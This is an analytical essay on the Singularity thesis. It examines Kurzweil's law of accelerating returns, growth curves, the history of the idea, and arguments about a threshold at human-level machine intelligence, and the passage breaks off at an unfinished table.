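# Exponential Technological Progress, Linear Expectations and the Singularity Thesis

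## The thesis, its parts and its history

The Singularity thesis is a forecast about the pace of technological change. Its proponents argue that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, while most people expect it to add a constant amount. The gap between actual and expected progress stays small for a long time and then becomes enormous. They therefore expect most people to be unprepared for the Singularity, the period when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast for an unaided human mind to follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, gave the thesis its best-known form, predicting human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

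Four claims go into this, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. People expect technological change to continue at its present pace.
2. Technology in fact grows exponentially, or faster.
3. Once machines pass human-level intelligence, change speeds up sharply.
4. This happens by about 2045.

The parts of the thesis are separate claims, and some could be true while others are false. If progress in computing stalled tomorrow, people might still extrapolate in straight lines, and they would then expect too much. If computing kept doubling for a century but clever machines still had to wait months for the results of experiments, as human scientists do, growth would be exponential without any sharp change when machines reached human-level intelligence. The date is also a separate claim, since everything else in the thesis could come true in 2150.

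Writers on the Singularity differ over which of these claims they accept. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of the Singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human). He also reported that one critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank thinking machines above earlier jumps in complexity. Eden's list reasonably omits linear expectation, which is a claim about observers. It would explain why a Singularity came as a surprise, but it gives no reason to think that one is coming.

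### Linear expectations

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses the term "intuitive linear" view for the expectation that today's pace will continue. He offers a mathematical reason for it, which is that an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short period. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a straight line with the curve's current slope is off by about a quarter of one per cent after a year. After fifty years, the quantity has grown 32-fold, while the line has reached only 4.5 times the starting value.

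The gap opens sooner when growth is faster. Suppose a quantity doubles three times in a year, from 7.5 to 60. A linear observer adds the same gain of 52.5 and expects 112.5 a year later. If the doublings continue at the same rate, the figure will be 480. A more careful linear observer, who uses the slope at the end of the year instead of the average over it, expects about 185. After another year, the simple linear forecast is 165 and the exponential one is 3,840.

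Kurzweil describes a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted the hundred years as a measure of the work remaining at the current rate of progress. But he believes that the rate doubles every decade, so he expected the work to take 25 calendar years. By the same reasoning, the twenty-first century brings some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Both figures follow from applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 30 years and about 15,000 years instead, so his figures are a little optimistic, but the difference barely affects his point.

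His anecdotes are weaker evidence for linear thinking than he takes them to be. In one, biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years, since a full year's work had just covered one ten-thousandth of it. They were wrong, because if output doubles every year, the job takes between thirteen and fourteen years. But a linear forecast would have been ten thousand years, and Kurzweil reports that they expected a century or longer. A century corresponds to output doubling roughly every eleven years, so the biochemists had allowed for acceleration but greatly underestimated it.

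People can also overlook exponential growth because the early numbers are small, even if they don't expect progress to be linear. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, points out that the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew by the same factor in the same time, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous.

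Kurzweil recognises that people also make the opposite mistake of expecting too much. Investors in the Internet bubble of 1997–2000 expected far more than exponential growth could deliver, and he holds that people generally overestimate the short term and underestimate the long term. Linear extrapolation can explain only the long-term underestimates, because a straight line tangent to an exponential curve lies below it everywhere except where they touch. He attributes the short-term overestimates to people leaving out necessary details.

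### Five growth curves

In everyday speech, "exponential" means little more than "fast", but the arguments over the thesis depend on distinguishing five curves. In the table, x is the quantity, t is the number of time periods, and every curve starts at 1.

| Curve | Rule | Formula | x at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds the same amount each period | x = 1 + t | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5; 6 |
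| Exponential | multiplies by the same factor each period | x = 2^t | 1; 2; 4; 8; 16; 32 |
| Double exponential | the number of doublings per period itself doubles | x = 2^(2^t − 1) | 1; 2; 8; 128; 32,768; 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic | percentage growth rises in proportion to x | x = 5/(5 − t) | 1; 1.25; 1.67; 2.5; 5; infinite |
| Logistic (S-curve), ceiling 1,000 | percentage growth falls as x nears the ceiling | x = 1,000/(1 + 999·2^(−t)) | 1; 2.0; 4.0; 7.9; 15.8; 31.0 |

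The easiest way to tell these kinds of growth apart is by how long the quantity takes to double. Under linear growth the doubling time keeps lengthening. Going from 1 to 2 takes one period, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. Under exponential growth the doubling time stays constant. Under double exponential growth it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so x is finite at every date, however large it gets.

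Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = c·x², whereas exponential growth follows dx/dt = r·x, so in hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate rises with the level. In the example, the first doubling takes 2.5 periods, the next 1.25, the next 0.625, and so on. These times add up to 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into five periods, and the formula has no finite value at t = 5. The curve begins more slowly than the others in the table, which makes it easy to overlook.

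Kurzweil claims that computing has grown faster than exponentially. He found that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, and he calls this double exponential growth. But doubling times also shrink in hyperbolic growth, which, unlike double exponential growth, reaches infinity in a finite time. A few such figures are not enough to tell which of the two curves computing is following.

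The logistic curve causes the most trouble for forecasters, because its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. If both curves start at 1 and the logistic has a ceiling of 1,000, then after five of the initial doubling times the logistic stands at 31 and the exponential at 32. After ten, they stand at 506 and 1,024; after fifteen, at 970 and 32,768. The logistic's percentage growth rate falls by the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 31 out of 1,000 it has fallen by only about three per cent. A forecaster with data on the first five doublings would have to tell 31 from 32 to know whether there is a ceiling of 1,000 or none at all, and few records of technology are precise enough for that.

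Sceptics of the thesis often argue, correctly, that a run of steady doublings does not prove that the doublings will continue. But it also does not show that a ceiling is near, because the same five data points can fit a ceiling of a thousand or a million. Kurzweil accepts that each technology exhausts its potential, but he expects a successor to take over each time and keep overall growth going.

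### History of the idea

The American historian Henry Adams (1904) made much of the argument before computers existed, in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography. He measured progress by the power the world drew from coal, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end of that period as at the start. He checked this rate against the power of an ocean steamer, which was 30,000 horsepower in 1905. Halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

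Adams complained about other people's expectations as well. Two generations had shared John Stuart Mill's belief that a stationary period would follow the burst of new power, and statisticians still assumed that consumption would stay nearly level. That is an expectation of no growth, which is a worse error than expecting linear growth. For the longer run he tried a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. Starting from 2, that gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, a double exponential. He admitted that any other formula would do as well. He also saw that growth might end, since the mind would have to reach a limit if it behaved like a vegetable. He forecast that Americans living in the year 2000 would control unlimited power and think in complexities unimaginable to earlier minds. He wrote that the mind "would need to jump" to keep up for another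 generation.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence. Kurzweil presents it as a quotation from von Neumann and reads into it the idea that progress is exponential. But the words are Ulam's summary of a conversation, and "ever accelerating" fits many curves besides an exponential. Ulam also doesn't mention thinking machines in the sentence.

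The British mathematician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on any historical trend, and would hold even if technology had advanced linearly until someone built the machine.

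Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Good's machine with von Neumann's word "singularity", first in a 1983 magazine article and most influentially in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, accelerating technology would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the human brain. He based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

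Unlike most writers on the subject, Vinge also described what failure would look like. He expected that if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec projected trends in computing hardware forward and expected machines to have the computing power to match the brain before 2010. A decade later he moved his date for human-level machines to 2040. Kurzweil says Moravec reached the same conclusion that Kurzweil did in his own first book, that machines would reach the human level within the first half of the twenty-first century.

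Kurzweil combined these ideas under a general law. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the 2001 essay, he set out the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The 2005 book added the detailed timetable, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both of its main dates. Unlike Good and Vinge, he sees the Singularity as a merger of human beings with their technology, so he expects the civilisation that follows to still be human.

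The argument about linear perception reached its widest audience in 2015, when Tim Urban retold it, with credit to Kurzweil, in a long illustrated essay on his blog, Wait But Why. One drawing shows a stick figure standing on a graph of human progress just before the line turns almost straight up. The figure sees only the gentle slope behind it.

An exponential curve has no knee, or point where it suddenly turns upward. The picture is persuasive, but it wrongly implies that there is one, as Kurzweil does when he writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve". On a chart that covers ten doublings, the line seems to take off around the seventh. On a chart that covers twenty, the first ten look flat and the line seems to take off around the seventeenth. The position of the bend depends on how many doublings the chart covers, so the shape of the curve cannot show that the present is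 a special moment.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. Kurzweil illustrates this with y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. History could contain a singularity in this sense only if growth were hyperbolic, because the hyperbolic curve is the only one of the five that reaches infinity at a definite date. No one expects an infinite number of computers, so when a formula fitted to past data gives infinity in some year, it is reasonable to infer that the formula stops being valid before then. Growth could then just as well slow down as take a new form.

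Vinge instead meant a point at which "our models must be discarded". People today cannot foresee what minds greater than theirs will do, so prediction fails there, whatever the shape of the growth curve. The usual comparison is with a black hole, whose event horizon hides everything inside it from an outside observer. Eden argues that the modern term comes from black holes, not from mathematical infinities. That origin fits Vinge's usage better than the 1958 obituary's. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians, and in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves wildly and approaches no limit, not even infinity. The obituary's one sentence is not enough to show whether they intended the allusion, but if they did, unpredictability was part of the idea from the start.

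Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2007 that extending today's trend lines past the arrival of superhuman machines contradicts Vinge's claim that no one can see beyond that horizon. Kurzweil argues that looking beyond it is difficult but possible, because people can reason abstractly about things they have not experienced. He then describes what lies beyond at length, including a figure for machine intelligence at the end of the century.

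Kurzweil's own definition, the third in circulation and the most modest, is change that is extremely fast but finite. He says that mathematically there is no rupture and growth rates stay finite, and that the curve only looks vertical "from our currently limited framework". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used "Singularity" in much this way in July 2026, when he said that it had begun while describing a single exponential with no decisive tipping point.

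An exponential curve has no knee, though, no point where it suddenly turns steep, so "extremely fast" has to be judged against something other than the curve. Kurzweil judges it against the unenhanced human mind, and the Singularity begins when such a mind can no longer keep up. The date therefore depends on people as well as machines. Kurzweil accepts that people who merge with the technology could follow the change, and that the break in history would be much less abrupt for them.

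## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a growth model

Kurzweil supports his forecast with the law of accelerating returns, his account of what makes technology keep doubling and whether that cause will last.

### How the law works

Kurzweil argues that every improvement makes later improvements easier, because engineers use the machines of one generation to design and build the next. People designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. In his answer to Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he pointed out that they were by then using computer workstations that worked out many details of the next generation's design. He finds the same feedback in biology, where DNA provided a way to record the results of evolution, and organs such as the brain could evolve quickly once animals had basic body plans.

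As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it. Kurzweil thinks this is why the growth rate itself has risen.

Kurzweil calls a method a paradigm and holds that each one follows an S-curve, with progress slowing as the method nears its limits, until another takes over and begins its own S-curve. He counts five paradigms in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected the fifth to reach its limit by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

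### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical version covers only the tools and the money. It has no S-curves in it. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, so knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate. The solution is W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), an ordinary exponential, and V grows at the same rate.

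He then lets spending on computation grow exponentially too, as e^(gt), and assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by power. With the constants gathered into k, this becomes

dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now k·e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate over time gives

W = W0·exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential.

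Kurzweil got this step wrong in the 2001 essay. He gave the solution as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and called it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Because the exponent contains t squared, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not by the same factor as in a double exponential. The difference takes several periods to become large. With the simplest constants, 2^(t²) reaches 65,536 after four periods, which is twice the double exponential 2^(2^t − 1). After five periods, it reaches 34 million and the double exponential reaches 2.1 billion. After ten, the figures are about 10^30 and 10^308.

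The slip does little damage to his case. He gave a correct double exponential in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). The formula that he fitted to twentieth-century computers is also a true double exponential. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula is

S = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The model implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Its fit to real machines can be checked against the long records of technological performance.

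A more serious problem is that the fitted formula is inconsistent with the derivation's treatment of spending. In the derivation, the growth rate of computing rises exactly as fast as spending does. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year, so spending on computation should have risen at the same rate. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation in 2005 at about a trillion dollars a year. The model would therefore require spending of almost $300 billion a year in 1905, before electronic computers existed.

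Actual spending must have grown much faster than that, and with faster growth the model predicts far too much acceleration. If spending grows 5 per cent a year from the same starting point, the predicted doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to about ten days in 2000, whereas by Kurzweil's own count it fell to about a year. Most of the benefit of the extra money must have been lost, and the obvious explanation is that each advance took more effort than the last. Kurzweil's equations have no term for this effect, though economists have since measured it in several fields of research.

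### Returns to knowledge

Kurzweil's model is based on his assumption that doubling knowledge doubles computing power. He calls this conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If a new kind of circuit doubles speed and a better algorithm halves the work, together they give a fourfold gain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already worked out what happens without this caution. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* assumes that each addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially. If computers add the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if people keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them.

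Moravec thought his own assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation. When he weakened the assumption, the infinity remained, disappearing only when computing power was merely proportional to knowledge. Four years later, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reduced the problem to the equation dx/dt = x^p. The feedback exponent p measures how strongly the present level of x speeds up its own growth. Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1, but x becomes infinite at a finite date if p is even slightly higher.

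The table compares several assumptions, with W starting at 1 and all other constants set to 1.

| How knowledge grows | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish | dW/dt = W^0.5 | W = (1 + t/2)², slower than exponential |
| Returns are proportional | dW/dt = W | W = e^t, exponential |
| Returns are proportional and spending grows exponentially | dW/dt = e^t·W | W = exp(e^t − 1), double exponential |
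| Returns slightly more than proportional | dW/dt = W^1.1 | W = (10/(10 − t))^10, infinite at t = 10 |
| Returns rise with the square | dW/dt = W² | W = 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 |

Kurzweil's assumption of proportional returns is therefore exactly on the boundary between different kinds of growth, and he gives no strong reason why technology should stay there. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found the same sensitivity in a wider range of models, where even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

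Kurzweil set out the solutions that become infinite in the 2005 appendix, but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data so far looked like a double exponential. He also derived that curve from network effects. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network rises with the square of the number of its members. Kurzweil thought this too generous, since doubling the size of the Internet does not double its value to him, and he preferred n·log(n), where n is the number of members. This led him to the equation dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which also gives a double exponential, though the solution he printed is too large by a constant factor. If he had used Metcalfe's square instead, the same argument would have led to infinity at a finite date, so the result depends heavily on a rough estimate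 of a network's value.

A model with diminishing returns explains past growth more easily than Kurzweil's version does. If p is below 1 and spending grows at a rate g, the growth of knowledge settles into an ordinary exponential with rate g/(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and spending growing 5 per cent a year, knowledge would double about every 1.4 years, which is close to the historical doubling time in computing. Decades of steady doubling are therefore compatible with research getting harder, but they depend on spending continuing to grow. If spending levelled off, growth would become slower than exponential.

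All these equations also treat the feedback as instantaneous, but designing a chip, building a factory and putting the product to use take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centers its analysis of self-improving AI on this delay and concludes that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the cycle could get no shorter. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's law, because a doubling time cannot keep shrinking below the time it takes to make and use the next set of tools unless each set brings larger gains than the last.

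### The 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure, 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, comes from his estimate that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, not from these equations.

If the rate of progress doubles at the start of each decade and then holds steady, the first decade brings 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, and the second brings 40. The first half of the third decade, at eight times the original rate, brings another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25. A full century brings 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the progress made in t years is (10/ln 2)·(2^(t/10) − 1), which gives about 67 years of progress in 25 years and about 14,800 in a century.

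The choice between stepwise and smooth doubling also affects estimates of past progress. Stepwise doubling makes the whole twentieth century equal to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and smooth doubling makes it equal to about 14. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives about 25 years, while Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary collection of his essays, gives 25 in one essay and 20 in another. His comparison between the two centuries does not depend on the method. Ten doublings separate them, so the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth.

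Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. On Kurzweil's account, the world would match the progress of the whole twentieth century in 14 years, then do so again in seven, "and so on". If each step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 28 years. But if the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, successive steps of this size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, similarly describes the Singularity as the point where the rate of progress breaks down, usually by going to infinity, whereas Kurzweil's rate is finite at every date.

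The harder problem is to say what the rate measures, because the same history of computing can support very different figures. Kurzweil writes that computing took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second per $1,000, and that by 2001 it was adding as much every day. If progress means the amount of computing power added, annual doubling makes the rate of progress double every year too, and the century would hold about 10^30 years of progress. If progress means the number of doublings, annual doubling gives exactly 100 years of progress in a century, which is the linear view Kurzweil set out to refute. His own fitted formula, in which the doublings speed up, gives about 200 years.

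The estimate of one doubling per decade refers to the rate of "paradigm shifts", or large changes in method, rather than to either of these measures. Kurzweil's charts of evolutionary milestones depend on judgments about which changes are large enough to count. He also says that the "order" of an evolutionary process, meaning how well information fits a purpose, increases exponentially. He gives no unit for order, and without one it is impossible to tell an exponential increase from any other kind.

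One of Kurzweil's own examples shows how much the choice of measure matters. He reports that between 1985 and 2000 the price of speech recognition software fell from $5,000 to $50 and its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, both hundredfold changes. Over the same period, its accuracy went from "poor" to "good". Accuracy probably mattered more than vocabulary size to someone dictating a letter, but it could not have grown exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

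### The stacked S-curves

New paradigms can keep the total growing exponentially as old ones level off only if they arrive soon enough and offer enough improvement. If each paradigm allows ten doublings, at one a year, and every successor arrives five years late, the average doubling time lengthens from one year to one and a half, but growth is still exponential over the long run. If each successor instead arrives on time but allows only half as many doublings as the paradigm before it, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20 doublings. Even with an endless supply of new paradigms, growth would then level off at about a million times the starting level, so a series of S-curves can combine into one larger S-curve.

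Kurzweil gives an economic reason for expecting each new paradigm to arrive on time. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds to replace it and research money flows into the alternatives, so the next technology is usually in use in some niche before the old one reaches its limit. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios and were ready to replace tubes in computers.

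This explains why people look for a successor, but not why one should exist. Despite demand for faster travel, no faster airliner replaced Concorde when it left service in 2003. The four successful transitions between paradigms in computing are real evidence for Kurzweil's law, but he chose computing because it had kept improving. A field whose last paradigm had no successor would look like a single S-curve, and nobody would use it to illustrate the law. He claims that the law applies to all technology and can be measured precisely in information technologies, where the evidence for it is much better.

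### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil often places the present at a turning point. In 2001 he wrote that productivity was reaching the steep part of its exponential curve, and that linear economic models break down after the curve's "knee". He also compared computing to the story in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square as on the one before. He said that computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, so the world was entering the second half of the chessboard, where the emperor gets into trouble.

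An exponential curve has no such turning point, and the halfway point of the chessboard depends on where one starts counting. By Kurzweil's formula, computing had gone through about 48 doublings since 1900, which would put it three-quarters of the way across the board.

His productivity figures do not show an exponential reaching its steep part either. He reported that American labour productivity had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 per cent a year after that, with 5.3 per cent in one quarter of 2000. An exponential curve has a constant percentage growth rate. A lasting rise in that rate would be evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but a few good years could just as well be a boom.

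A double exponential changes character gradually, as its doubling time shrinks. According to Kurzweil's formula, the price-performance of computing doubled about every 14 months in 2000 and will double about every eight months in 2045. Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, but the formula has no special point in that year.

### Limits of matter and energy

Critics have long objected that nothing can grow exponentially for ever on a finite planet. Kurzweil mentions the usual example of a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, which multiplies until food and space run out. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two other resources, both "relatively unbounded". The first is its own growing order, meaning the better tools that each stage supplies. The second is the variety in its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts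 that matter and energy limit computation, but calculates that civilisation will not approach that limit this century.

Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, tried to estimate when the Internet would reach the energy limit. He started from estimates that the Internet used the output of 30 nuclear power stations, or 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and concluded that it would need all the world's electricity by about 2062. The date does not follow from his assumptions. In his projection, stored information doubles every year while electricity use rises by the same 30 power stations a year. By 2045 the information has grown about four-billion-fold and electricity use only 33-fold, so he has unwittingly assumed an enormous gain in efficiency. Without any gain, the Internet would have used up the world's electricity in less than six years.

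The amount of energy available today is a poor guide to how far computing can go, because engineers keep reducing the energy each calculation needs. Lahoz-Beltra accepts that more efficient machines could make the Singularity possible later, and calls the necessary change a "paradigm shift". Kurzweil would agree, but they disagree about whether that shift will come in time.

Efficiency has limits as well, and fast growth reaches even remote limits quickly. Kurzweil applies this reasoning to the brain's complexity, where it supports his forecast. He calculates that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, computers would match it only about nine years later than he expects, and if it were a billion times more complex, about 24 years later. Similarly, raising a physical limit a billionfold would delay reaching it by only a couple of decades. The physicist Seth Lloyd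 calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 of computing passes that figure around 2090, within the century that he considered safe from such limits. A thousand dollars might buy more than a kilogram, but at that pace the extra weight would delay the limit by only a few years.

Money may run short much sooner. The double exponential requires spending on computation to grow exponentially, but this spending can grow faster than the rest of the economy only until it makes up most of the economy. After that, it can grow no faster than the economy. Neither of Kurzweil's unbounded resources removes this limit, unless better computers also make the whole economy grow faster.

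## The threshold at human-level machine intelligence

Kurzweil's formula for the growth of computing applies the same rule to every year. Under such a formula, computing power can pass the level of the human brain and keep doubling as before, so the formula cannot show that anything special happens at that point. Kurzweil makes that claim with a separate argument, the threshold model, in which change speeds up sharply once machines reach human-level intelligence.

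### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil makes the argument in pieces, across the 2001 essay and his later books. In order, the steps are:

1. The human brain performs about 2 × 10^16 calculations a second.
2. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so $1,000 will buy that much around 2023.
3. People can learn the necessary software from the brain itself.
4. Machines will therefore match human intelligence.
5. A machine that matches human intelligence passes it at once, because it can copy skills and runs faster.
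6. Machines more intelligent than people then design still better machines, faster each time.
7. Technology changes too fast for an unaided human mind to follow.

For step 1, Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He called this result conservatively high. In *The Singularity Is Near* he used 10^16 for a machine that does what a brain does, and 10^19 for one that copies a particular person's brain in full detail. By *The Singularity Is Nearer* his working figure for an ordinary brain was 10^14, 200 times lower than his first estimate. Under his price formula, that reduction would bring the date forward by about seven years, but he kept it at 2029. Keeping the date is consistent with the lower estimate if software, not hardware, determines the date.

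Other estimates of brain capacity range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^19, according to figures from Sandberg cited in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020). By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy the lowest of these capacities around 2015, the median around 2031 and the highest around 2046. So if computing keeps to his curve, a difference of more than eleven powers of ten between estimates moves step 2 by only about thirty years.

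Kurzweil held that machines would need the right software as well as powerful hardware to reach human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from studying the human brain. Researchers could slice and scan the brains of dead people or, by about 2030, examine living brains from inside with robots the size of blood cells. In a second route he listed, engineers would train large artificial neural networks and have them read the world's literature.

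His example for step 5 is speech recognition. His team spent years training one research computer to recognise speech, and any other computer can now load the result in seconds. People cannot pass on their knowledge of French or *War and Peace* that way. He also estimated that electronic circuits are ten million times as fast as the brain's connections.

Copying and speed would lift machines well above people, but only once. A team of engineers that suddenly works a thousand times faster produces a thousand times more and then stays at that level. Its output keeps accelerating only if the team uses that output to become better engineers, which is step 6. Kurzweil illustrates this step with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year would be like a millennium. Once they are a million times more intelligent and faster,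 an hour would bring a century of progress. Both figures count only the gain in speed, since a million hours is 114 years, and he allows no time for experiments or construction.

### The gap between 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil places the Singularity sixteen years after machines reach human-level intelligence, which is odd if they surpass humans as soon as they match them. *The Singularity Is Near* gives two reasons for the delay, one about quantity and one about skill.

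Kurzweil calculates that in the early 2030s the computing capacity the world adds each year will roughly equal that of all living human brains. He doesn't consider this a profound enough change to count as the Singularity. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, as much as ten billion brains at 10^16 each. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of humanity, and he uses that figure to date the Singularity.

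His other reason is that an average person can't design a better mind. He writes that a hundred people from a shopping mall would make little progress on artificial intelligence, even if their thinking were sped up. A machine that can pass for human in conversation, his test for 2029, is closer to the shoppers than to trained engineers, so it would still need time to master the engineers' skills.

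This second reason is sensible, but it moves the threshold to the point where machines can do the work of the people who build them. Machines could reach that point before or after they can hold a conversation.

Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 is harder to reconcile with the threshold model. He extends the hardware curve through 2029 as though human-level machines made no difference to it. If those machines did speed up progress, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second before 2045, and the Singularity would come early. He could answer that the curve already bends upward and that machines doing the design work will keep it bending. But then 2029 would be an ordinary point on a smooth curve rather than a threshold.

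### Versions that need no trend

Good's and Vinge's arguments avoid this problem because neither requires smooth exponential growth before the threshold. That also makes them harder to check. A century of data on computing prices could count against Kurzweil's argument, but it has little bearing on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in a 2010 article. *The Singularity*, his later reply to 26 commentaries, describes a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The 2010 article has three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human; and if that happens, there will soon be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above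 a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision, prevents it. Chalmers is far less precise than Kurzweil about timing, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Copying a brain might not qualify, because a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original, and its makers might not know how to make it more intelligent. This is a difficulty for Kurzweil's step 3, unless engineers also learn from scanning how the brain works.

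The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. If every generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as capable as the first designer. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Both cases fit Good's description of machines that design better machines.

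### The feedback exponent

The same distinction appears in the equation

dI/dt = c·I^p

where I is capability, c is a constant and p is the feedback exponent, as in Moravec's equation. The proportional growth rate, c·I^(p − 1), falls as capability rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1 and rises if p is above 1.

The table gives one case of each. All three start at I = 1 and initially grow at a rate of 50 per cent a year (c = 0.5).

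| p | Solution | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
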